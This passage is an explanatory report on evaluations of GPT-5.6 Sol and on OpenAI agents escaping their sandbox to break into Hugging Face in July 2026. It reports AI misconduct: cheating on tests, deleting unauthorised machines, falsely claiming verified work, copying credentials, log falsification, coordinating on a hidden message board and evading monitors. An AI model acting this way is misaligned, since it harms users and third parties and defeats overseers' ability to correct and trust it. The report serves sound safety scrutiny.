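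METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task disallows. On one task, Sol put exploits in its trial submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR did not publish the cheating rate and noted that prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

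### What a time horizon measures

METR had set out to measure Sol's time horizon. It judges the length of a task by how long a skilled person needs, so the time horizon is a measure of difficulty. The model itself is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. For the rest, it relies on experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.
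2. The model attempts each task six times.
3. Software and staff flag runs that may involve cheating. Several people then review these runs and correct the scores where necessary.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the model's chance of success from the human time.
5. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve uses the logarithm of the time a task takes a person, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from eight to sixteen. In the form METR uses, the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *h* is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 11.3 hours and β is 1, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 2.8 hours.

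The 50% figure can hide a lot of variation between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, and the people METR timed had little background knowledge of them, so an eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean a model can replace an experienced employee for a day.

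### Three answers from the same runs

Sol's result depended on what METR did with the runs in which it caught the model cheating:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

For example, suppose Sol attempts a 20-hour task six times. It passes three times by cheating, passes once without cheating, and fails twice without cheating. Its success rate is 17% if cheating counts as failure, 33% if METR discards the runs with cheating, and 67% if cheating counts as success. Only the last figure would suggest a time horizon of more than 20 hours.

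Each way of handling the cheating runs has a flaw. Counting them as failures may understate what Sol can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives Sol credit for answers it got by cheating. Discarding them makes the estimate too high if Sol cheats mostly when it is stuck, because the remaining runs are the ones that were going well.

Discarding runs also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which helps explain why the confidence interval is so wide. Its upper end, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR calculates the interval by repeatedly drawing random samples from its results and refitting the curve to each one. With few long tasks left, the estimate depends heavily on which ones each sample includes.

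The 11.3-hour figure is the most useful of the three for someone who wants work done within the rules. It put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. It may still be too high, since any cheating METR missed would count as success. The other two estimates are far above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considers its task suite unreliable.

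METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and that it did not reach Critical in self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. The conclusion is plausible, but less independent than METR's own measurement would have been.

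OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve METR's post. METR said it understood the review to be a check for confidential information, and that it had not changed its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

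Measurement remained difficult after Sol. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### Replaying past conversations

METR's tasks could not show how often Sol would misbehave in normal use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) argues that most safety tests have this problem because they cover too few situations, don't represent real use, and are easy for a model to recognise as tests.

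OpenAI's alternative is deployment simulation, which it also used to check Sol for harmful content. It replays past conversations with the new model. For example, if someone had asked GPT-5.5 to repair a program, Sol would receive the same conversation up to that point and continue from there. An automatic grader then checks Sol's replies for misconduct.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compared such forecasts with what earlier models did after release. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast might be 15 or about 7. Some errors were much larger. The method also could not measure behavior that occurred less than once in 200,000 messages, so it is poorly suited to finding rare catastrophic behavior.

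Agent sessions are harder to replay because a replayed command could delete a real file, so OpenAI has another model imitate the tools, using a copy of the code from the time and records of how the real tools responded. To check how realistic the simulations were, OpenAI asked Sol to tell real sessions from simulated ones. Sol mistook the simulated session for the real one 42% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected from guessing.

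Judging by the simulation, Sol was somewhat more honest than GPT-5.5 in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. It misrepresented whether it had completed its work about 30% less often and concealed uncertainty 10% less often. OpenAI tested many categories without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so some of the differences it found may be due to chance.

The results for coding agents were worse. OpenAI replayed sessions in which its staff had used GPT-5.5 or an early version of Sol, then had GPT-5.5 and Sol each write the next turn. A monitor graded misconduct from 0 to 4. Severity 3 is conduct that a reasonable user "would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", such as deleting cloud data without approval, disabling a monitoring system or uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service. Severity 4 is conduct that is part of a broader misaligned plan, which OpenAI had not seen from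 Sol.

Sol took severity 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored real use of Sol inside the company. It wrote that the absolute rates "remain low", but gave the rates for each model only in a chart. The rates for dishonesty in ChatGPT and for reasoning about tests also appear only in charts.

Transformer read the longest bar for severity 3 as 0.00251, or about 1 in 400. Mowshowitz interpreted this bar as the rate of circumventing restrictions, so the rate for all severity 3 conduct is probably higher. Transformer described the figure as a share of tasks, but OpenAI graded only the last turn of each session. A job with many turns would give Sol more chances to overstep.

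At a rate of 1 in 400, an engineer who gave Sol 20 instructions a day would get a serious violation about once a month. Mowshowitz thought the rate was "not that low" and suggested it was an underestimate because users don't notice some violations. But the violations were counted by a monitor, so any undercount depends on how many it missed. The rate for the public could be lower than OpenAI's, because the company's staff often use the highest reasoning efforts, where OpenAI suspects the problem is worse.

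### Three cases inside OpenAI

OpenAI published short accounts of three incidents that its monitor had found in real internal use.

In the first case, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Sol could not find them where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It stopped programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. Sol later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost, and stopped when the user objected.

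In another case, Sol edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation. According to the monitor, Sol knew it had not. When the user challenged the claim, Sol found that the script had inserted the known answer instead of calculating it.

In the last case, a job on a remote computer could not read its files in the cloud. Sol searched hidden folders on the user's own machine for saved login credentials, copied them to the remote computer and restarted the job. The user had asked Sol to keep the job running, but had not given it permission to look for credentials or move them.

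The three cases need different safeguards, and a rule against deleting files would not have prevented them all. The virtual machine and credentials cases call for tighter limits on what the agent can access. The false claim in the research draft required no special access, and someone had to check the work to discover it.

### Deleted files after the public release

OpenAI disclosed Sol's tendency to overstep in the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on 26 June, before the public could use the model. Within days of the July release, developers reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files. An entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), also mentions the deletion of entire databases. The entry's AI-generated summary doesn't establish how many people lost data.

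Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, said OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" of deletions (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). He said the deletions most commonly happened when users gave Codex full access to the computer and ran it without a sandbox or automatic review. Sol would try to point HOME, a setting that records the location of the user's personal folder, to a temporary folder, and would then delete the personal folder by mistake.

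Sottiaux called this an "honest mistake", which seems fair for the deletions he described. Sol was trying to clean up a temporary folder, whereas in the virtual machine case it deliberately substituted machines the user hadn't named. His explanation is less convincing for the reported loss of production databases, which companies don't normally keep in an employee's personal folder. Sottiaux said only that this was the most common situation, but Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* presented his explanation as covering almost all cases.

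### UK AISI's tests

UK AISI looked for a more dangerous kind of misconduct, in which a model deliberately sabotages AI safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as used on earlier models. The model works as a research assistant in a simulated AI company, and testers check whether it does safety work badly on purpose.

In tests that did not prompt Sol towards sabotage, UK AISI found no confirmed case of it sabotaging safety research, and Sol never refused to help with the research. UK AISI also placed Sol in situations where sabotage was already under way. Sol actively continued the sabotage in about 1% of runs, compared with 1% for GPT-5.5 and 2% for GPT-5.4. In 76% of the runs where it continued the sabotage, Sol reasoned about it but did not tell the user. The results are good evidence against a strong tendency to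 sabotage safety research, though they cover only a limited range of situations.

Cheating was much more common, with Sol attempting it in 12% of samples in UK AISI's hacking tests. GPT-5.5 attempted it in 15%. On one impossible task, Sol ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at the institute. OpenAI later disclosed that misconduct by its models during testing in July had reached other companies' systems.

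UK AISI's finding that Sol cheated less often than GPT-5.5 seems to conflict with METR's finding that Sol cheated more than any public model it had tested. The two organisations used different tasks and instructions, so both could be right. METR's comparison may not include GPT-5.5, since its results page lists GPT-5.5 among the models without a published time horizon. UK AISI could also read Sol's full chain of thought but not GPT-5.5's. That should have made cheating easier to find in Sol, so it is unlikely to explain the lower rate. But OpenAI's summary gives no sample sizes, and the difference of three percentage points could be due to chance.

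In another test, UK AISI gave models machine-learning tasks and told them to aim for impossibly good scores. In its chain of thought, Sol often described its own strategies as cheating, then played them down or left them out when it reported to the user. It also sometimes anticipated how testers might check its work and took more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 to avoid those checks.

### Does Sol know when it is being tested?

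A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. Apollo Research therefore checked how often Sol's reasoning included statements that it was being tested for alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. Such statements appeared in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for an earlier version of GPT-5.5.

The drop could mean that Sol recognises fewer tests, or that it recognises them as often but mentions it less, in which case testers have lost a warning sign. Apollo's figures are consistent with both explanations. When Sol did seem to recognise a test, it often misunderstood the test's purpose. In about 70% of samples from one set of tests, it was completely wrong about what Apollo was measuring.

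OpenAI measured a broader behavior it calls metagaming, which means reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model, whether or not the model thinks it is in a test. Sol metagamed slightly more than GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort, especially on impossible coding tasks.

These results are compatible with Apollo's, because Sol may write about its grader without writing that it is in a test. Mowshowitz suspected that Sol was recognizing tests in this way without saying so. That is possible, but the published results don't show whether Sol reached a conclusion it didn't write down.

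Metagaming makes test results harder to interpret. A model may behave well because it expects to be checked, or carelessly because it thinks nothing real is at stake. OpenAI found very little metagaming in its deployment simulations, which is a good reason to trust them more than artificial tests. But it detected metagaming by reading the chain of thought, so this evidence also depends on the model writing down what it is considering. In some tests, written metagaming fell substantially during training, and OpenAI acknowledged that such reasoning might not remain visible.

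Apollo Research also tested Sol for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Its *Scheming research* reports no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the other OpenAI models Apollo tested. This comparison does not show that Sol never schemes.

### What monitors still catch

Monitors that read Sol's chain of thought could still detect much of its misconduct. On average, OpenAI found them about as effective for Sol as for GPT-5.5. They were better at detecting when Sol was about to destroy a user's work, because Sol described its planned deletions more explicitly. They were worse on some tasks with broken tools or no possible solution. In those tasks, Sol's reasoning could look honest even though its final answer presented unchecked work as finished, so a monitor needs to read both.

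UK AISI also found that monitors with access to Sol's reasoning remained effective, especially when they saw the original text rather than a summary. Monitors that saw only its actions were much less reliable. A company that uses Sol as an agent may not be able to tell from a log of commands why Sol ran them.

OpenAI also tested whether models could follow instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. A model that can control its reasoning might one day be able to disguise it. For reasoning of about 5,000 tokens, Sol succeeded 1.3% of the time, up from 0.4% for GPT-5.5. UK AISI found no evidence that Sol's limited control had invalidated monitoring of its reasoning.

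Models are also harder to monitor when they can solve problems without writing down their reasoning. UK AISI put Sol's time horizon for maths problems without written reasoning at 3.6 minutes, up from 2.3 minutes for GPT-5.5. This was below the trend for the best public models, which is good for safety. For harder problems, Sol still depended on reasoning that a monitor could read.

### Why does Sol overstep?

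OpenAI's main explanation is that it trained Sol to keep working when a task is difficult, which it thinks can lead the model to use methods the user or tester did not intend. It also found that Sol assumes an action is allowed unless someone has clearly prohibited it. In response to METR's results, OpenAI added that better instruction-following might have contributed. This explanation is less convincing for METR's tasks, since breaking a task's rules is itself a failure to follow instructions.

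Persistence fits the credentials case well, since Sol met an obstacle, found a way past it and restarted the job. OpenAI also noticed that overstepping was sometimes more pronounced when Sol's instructions emphasised persistence, as the company's explanation predicts.

But persistence doesn't explain why Sol claimed to have verified an equation, since a persistent assistant would have kept trying to do the calculation. Mowshowitz's explanation fits better. He thought Sol often prioritized appearing to succeed, even when this was obviously not what the user wanted. UK AISI's finding that Sol played down strategies it had itself described as cheating supports this explanation.

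Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* described a similar problem in April, before GPT-5.6 came out. It said that current models do sloppy work and oversell the results. It added that using AI for difficult work that is hard to check probably made these faults more common and easier to see. The essay was mainly about Anthropic's models, and some people had told the author that the problem was less bad in Codex. It suggests that Sol's faults were not entirely new or unique to OpenAI, but it is not direct evidence about Sol.

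Sol made fewer false claims in ordinary chat in OpenAI's simulation, which suggests that it has not simply become more deceptive. Most likely, it oversteps because it is more persistent in looking for a way to finish, and it misreports its work because of a separate tendency to make that work look successful. Clearer limits on permissions could therefore reduce overstepping, but they would not stop Sol from claiming to have done work it had not done.

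### Is visible misconduct reassuring?

METR called Sol's visible misconduct "a reassuring sign" about OpenAI's ability to catch something worse. METR argued that if OpenAI can detect cheating and concealment, it would probably also notice a model that was systematically seeking power or pretending to share its developers' aims. METR credited OpenAI with not training the model to make its chain of thought look better, because such training would have encouraged the model to hide its intentions. It also praised OpenAI's extensive internal monitoring and willingness to share incidents with METR.

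OpenAI's monitoring caught attempts at concealment as well as careless mistakes. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which Sol tried to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misconduct. It also published unflattering findings that it could have kept to itself. Outsiders would have less reason for confidence in a developer that reported no misconduct, unless they could check how hard it had looked.

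But catching obvious misconduct is weak evidence of how much subtle misconduct gets through. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of clumsy violations but only 10% of carefully hidden ones. If there were ten hidden violations, it would miss all ten about 35% of the time, leaving a long list of clumsy violations much like the record METR found reassuring. Transformer similarly objected that Apollo's finding could mean Sol had become better at hiding its awareness of tests.

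The argument therefore gives more reason to praise OpenAI's practices than to believe that Sol has no hidden aims. UK AISI provided more direct evidence when it found that Sol could not yet reliably develop and sustain subtle hidden reasoning without detection. OpenAI also tested its monitor on artificial examples of severity 4 conduct, but its system card doesn't say what share the monitor caught. That share would be more informative than the number of real violations the monitor found.

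METR warned that its reassurance might not last. It said that if a later model showed much less misconduct, testing before release could not determine whether the model had become better behaved or better at avoiding detection. To find out, an outside evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, including those it uses to train and monitor its models.

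## How did OpenAI's models come to break into Hugging Face?

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while trying to cheat on a hacking test. They escaped their sandbox, reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers and copied private code and data. Nobody had told them to attack the company. Most of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, but some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

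Developers use Hugging Face's website to share AI models and the datasets used to train and test them. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) disclosed the break-in, before the company knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI published a long technical report on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published the same day, is the fullest outside account. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research wrote it after six days at OpenAI's offices.

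### What was OpenAI testing?

The test was ExploitGym, in which a model must use a known software flaw to capture a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran them without the classifiers that block dangerous requests from the public. The agents also had neither the standing instructions that tell OpenAI's products to stay within bounds nor the second model that reviews risky actions.

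The lack of monitoring is harder to justify. OpenAI already used monitors to read models' chains of thought during many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not during these tests. Monitoring without intervening would not have limited what the models could do, so OpenAI could have used it without distorting the results.

The sandboxes had no direct internet connection. But agents sometimes need to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal server, running a product called Artifactory, that fetched software packages from the internet. The agents were supposed to work alone, but they all shared this server, and they came to use it to send each other messages and to get out of their sandboxes.

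### The warnings before the release

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note for other agents on the package server |
| 26 May | Agents use the server to reach the internet |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of the server |
| 27 June | Staff investigate an alert and let the test continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff discover that agents have taken over the server |
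| 7 July | Hacking tests resume on a rebuilt server |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

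An agent wrote the first note because it couldn't get a file that its task depended on: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents came across such notes and began to leave their own. According to OpenAI's list of events, an agent first wrote a file to the server even earlier, on 20 April. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board, as well as cases of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed.

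On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Staff traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue, and OpenAI's report gives no reason for this. Agents had taken control of the server on 26 June, but OpenAI did not find out until 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had crashed it.

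OpenAI then revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route they had used and rebuilt the server. It says the leaders responsible for the response, who were deciding whether testing could resume, did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. But the team in May and the staff on call in June had both seen it.

Rebuilding the server erased the messages, but the research model retained what it had learned. OpenAI had trained it during the weeks when agents had access to the message board and the internet. Agents regained internet access just after midnight UTC on 8 July, about three hours after the start of the earliest runs METR examined.

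When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, it had known for four days that agents had taken over one of its servers, but it did not yet know that they had escaped again. The three cases of internal misconduct that OpenAI had published with its safety tests did not include the takeover. OpenAI had some reason to treat the takeover as a separate matter, because its account of the June incident names the research model and not Sol. But by 9 July it was already running Sol through the same test on the rebuilt server.

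OpenAI's executives first spoke publicly about the incident on 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*. The two documents that OpenAI published on 26 August differ slightly on how serious the missed warnings were. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the accompanying article that they "should have".

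### What did the agents break into and take?

After reaching the internet, agents took over an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for later attacks. Modal confirmed the attack on its customer to Axios and said its own platform had remained secure.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials that were already exposed online and posted them on the message board. The next day, agents used exposed credentials like these, together with flaws they had discovered, to get into Hugging Face's own servers. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access in several groups of servers.

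OpenAI's report lists what they reached:

- They ran code on 41 of the production workers that process users' datasets, and took full control of at least one underlying machine.
- They downloaded four private code repositories and some private data, including a 731 MB file belonging to another hacking test.
- They collected credentials for Hugging Face's databases, cloud accounts, internal network and staff messaging platform.
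- They changed one private code repository and proposed adding the change to the main code, but it never reached a product.

Hugging Face found no evidence that the attacker had tampered with the public models, datasets or hosted apps, and it verified that its published software was clean. This limited the harm, because developers download models from the site and run them on their own computers, and an altered model could have spread the attack to many other organisations.

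The agents also logged in to other people's accounts. On 28 July, OpenAI said they had accessed four accounts on four services in this incident, and that a few more had been accessed in other tests. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys. OpenAI says this was a separate chain of events and that none of its customers' data was affected.

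It isn't clear what ended most of the attack. METR found that a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators it had identified, stopped at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. It suspects that some outside process shut them down, but doesn't know which process. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### How much of it was Sol?

Early reports made Sol's role look larger than it was. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that "a combination of OpenAI models" was to blame, naming Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", which made the second model sound like the company's next product. A week later, Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) described Altman as seeking a quick release of the model that "just hacked into Hugging Face". In an update the same day, OpenAI denied that any model planned for release had taken part in exploiting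 Hugging Face, and described the unnamed model as a research prototype.

METR estimated that the research model powered about 95% of the agents in the attack and Sol about 5%. These shares depend partly on how many agents of each model OpenAI was running, so they don't show that a Sol agent was less likely to join in.

Sol's part was still serious. One Sol agent repeated an attack that another agent had worked out to run code on a Hugging Face production worker. It obtained temporary credentials and tried to get wider access, but Hugging Face's systems blocked it. Another copied a small part of a private dataset into a public one. A third used a stolen credential from the message board to read ten protected rows of a dataset for testing AI models. Sol agents also created a repository with someone else's credentials and wrote on the message board.

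The research model found the main routes in and did most of the damage. OpenAI's denial about future products was also narrower than it might seem. One of the models that attacked OpenAI's own systems on 19 July came from the same family as Astra, the company's next major release, although OpenAI says its later training was different.

### Why did the agents do it?

OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training that had rewarded cheating. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw in the test to reach the original, copied it and earned a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI also reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common as training went on.

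The agents also rarely gave up, even on tasks they could not solve. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (OpenAI's system card put the total at 869). Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

The tasks that were never solved are not necessarily impossible. According to METR, the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be exploited in the intended way, which would be at least 269 tasks. Either that estimate is too high or some of the correct answers OpenAI had recorded came from cheating. Cheating is quite possible, because OpenAI's version of the test checked only whether the flag was right, not how the model got it.

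Time probably mattered as well as difficulty. Agents that did more reasoning were more likely to find and use the message board, and OpenAI had let some of them do far more reasoning than its products allow. An agent working on an impossible task has no natural stopping point, so it may keep searching until it finds something it shouldn't use.

The message board let the agents combine their work. OpenAI trains its models to share tasks through an official tool, and believes that the habit spread to agents that didn't have the tool. In training, an agent might leave a note as a reminder to itself. Another agent would find it, realise that it wasn't alone and start a conversation.

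Agents also accepted instructions from each other too readily. One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission.

These explanations are consistent with each other, but outside evidence supports only some of them. METR confirmed that impossible tasks and the message board were important. It did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so the claims about rewarded cheating and the official tool rest on OpenAI's analysis.

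### What METR found

According to METR's report, about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many knew that they were exceeding their task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote in its chain of thought. A few refused to take part, but more than 90% of the agents already active on the board joined in.

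METR and OpenAI describe the motive differently. OpenAI's technical report says the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". METR found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the flags, long before they attacked Hugging Face. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed a judge would check whether they had used the intended flaw. They went to Hugging Face mainly to learn how this judge worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version had no judge, so the agents could have passed by handing in the flags.

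The disagreement is partly about emphasis. OpenAI's shorter article also discusses the imagined judge. METR classified 97 of 100 sampled agents as interested in the scoring system and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. It judged that scoring was the main motive for about 60, though it had not checked these classifications closely.

The more important conflict concerns the agents' records. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of agents' actions affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found falsified actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%), where an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. These were small, obvious tests, and both investigations concluded that the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. OpenAI's statement and METR's finding can both be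 true only if the transcripts METR received differed from the logs OpenAI means. METR's evidence is more specific, and it is a reason not to rely on action logs alone. The agents showed little sign of trying to alter their chains of thought.

METR also described a kind of cooperation that OpenAI's account mentions only briefly. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, because the results might help others. Agents with little budget left came under pressure to volunteer. A group like this can do things that no single agent could, such as finding out what happens after an agent submits its answer and shuts down.

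METR's independence had limits. OpenAI chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and the break-in to its own cluster on 19 July. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR said it knew of no important omission that was not flagged there. The researchers could not run the research model themselves. The transcripts were so long that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. They noticed that its readings tended to favour the agent in the transcript, and could not rule out that Sol had misled them.

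One of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. OpenAI used the same phrase in its own article.

### Who noticed first?

Hugging Face's own monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort through security signals, flagged the attack, and staff shut the attacker out. The company reported the incident to law enforcement but did not say which agencies.

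OpenAI did not know at first that it was involved. On 17 July, the day after the disclosure, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether any of its data had been affected. The alert on 19 July concerned unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems, and at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them in response to its break-in, so the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, picked this out as his favourite detail.

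OpenAI's first announcement said that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is true of the activity on its own network, but a reader could easily think that OpenAI had also discovered the attack on Hugging Face. Three days after the announcement, Reuters reported that OpenAI had taken at least a week after the first troubling behaviour to realise it was responsible. According to OpenAI's later timeline, its agents reached the internet on 8 July and entered Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, but OpenAI did not realise it was responsible until 20 July.

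### Would the public safeguards have stopped it?

OpenAI says that the safeguards in its products would have identified the incident as unsafe. According to the company, its classifiers would have flagged the agents' answers on ExploitGym, and the reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI checked. It also says that its products' standing instructions and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside its task, and that the chain-of-thought monitor it was using by August would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

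METR did not test these claims, but it thought the classifiers would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions. That is reassuring about use by ordinary customers. But ExploitGym requires models to write exploits, so OpenAI could not have used the classifiers to protect Hugging Face without also blocking the test.

The 100-fold reduction comes from preliminary experiments that OpenAI designed after the incident. Even if it holds, some risk remains when a company runs so many agents. If 700 agents joined the attack, a 100-fold reduction would leave about seven. Those seven might have achieved little without the others, but a single agent started the message board.

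The monitor's result has a different weakness. OpenAI had studied the incident before it improved the monitor's ability to spot this kind of behaviour, so OpenAI had a good idea of what to look for. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and staff let the test run after security software alerted OpenAI on 27 June.

The public safeguards would therefore probably have prevented this incident if OpenAI had been able to use all of them. But they offer customers less protection than OpenAI's wording suggests, because the reviewing model is optional in Codex and UK AISI had repeatedly found universal jailbreaks that got past Sol's cyber safeguards.

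### Why Hugging Face used a Chinese model

Hugging Face had to reconstruct the attack from logs of more than 17,000 events. It first gave the logs to leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. The company did not name the providers. It then switched to GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, and finished in hours what it said would usually take days.

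Running the model on its own computers also let Hugging Face keep the stolen credentials in the logs within the company. Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need one. It added that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

The advice is sensible, but Hugging Face is unusually well placed to follow it. Many organisations have neither the hardware for a large model nor anyone who knows how to run it. Quick access to a commercial model with fewer restrictions would suit them better. OpenAI gave Hugging Face that access through its trusted access programme, but only after the attack.

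### What did OpenAI change?

OpenAI stopped its ExploitGym tests, locked away the research model's weights and, on 25 July, ended all work with that model and others derived from it. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. On 26 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

OpenAI has restricted internet access from its research systems and put risky code in stronger sandboxes, with separate layers of protection so that one flaw should not be enough to get out. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools in training or tests. After a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

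This last rule addresses the mistake of 27 June most directly, because uncertainty now leads to a pause. The rule still depends on people responding. OpenAI was working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds, and on tools to stop a whole class of tests at once.

OpenAI is also changing its training to reward models for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely, and for distrusting instructions from unauthorised agents. This should help with impossible tasks, though it might also teach models to abandon difficult ones too early. Removing the impossible tasks would be simpler, but METR notes that they aren't always easy to identify. The training could also lead to the problem METR warned of in June, where misconduct seems rarer only because models hide it better.

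### The demands on OpenAI

On 25 July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency". He asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power to build cyber defences, and for the details of the attack so that others could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI's technical report largely met the second request.

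By early August, 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the breach, according to *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026). Such a demand protects evidence for a possible investigation and does not accuse the company of breaking the law.

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, opened an investigation with a letter to Altman dated 9 September, citing "new, disturbing evidence" (Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). He gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and said it was reckless to have continued testing after detecting the behaviour (Stanciuc's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (2026)). ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reported that senators from both parties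 sent questions.

OpenAI's own dates support Hawley's basic complaint. It let the test continue on 27 June, and it resumed testing on 7 July, two days after finding that agents had taken over a server. The decision to resume is easier to defend, because OpenAI had by then closed the route it knew about. Whether either decision was reckless depends largely on what the people who made it knew about the message board and the earlier internet access.

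## Was GPT-5.6 better than Claude Fable?

GPT-5.6 Sol was cheaper than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 but not clearly better. In July 2026 the two were almost level on broad independent measures of ability. Sol had a small lead on the main independent index of coding agents, and many users preferred it for web searches and operating a computer. Fable was stronger at analysis and more likely to acknowledge gaps in its knowledge. Both companies have since released better models.

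### Which Anthropic model is the fair comparison?

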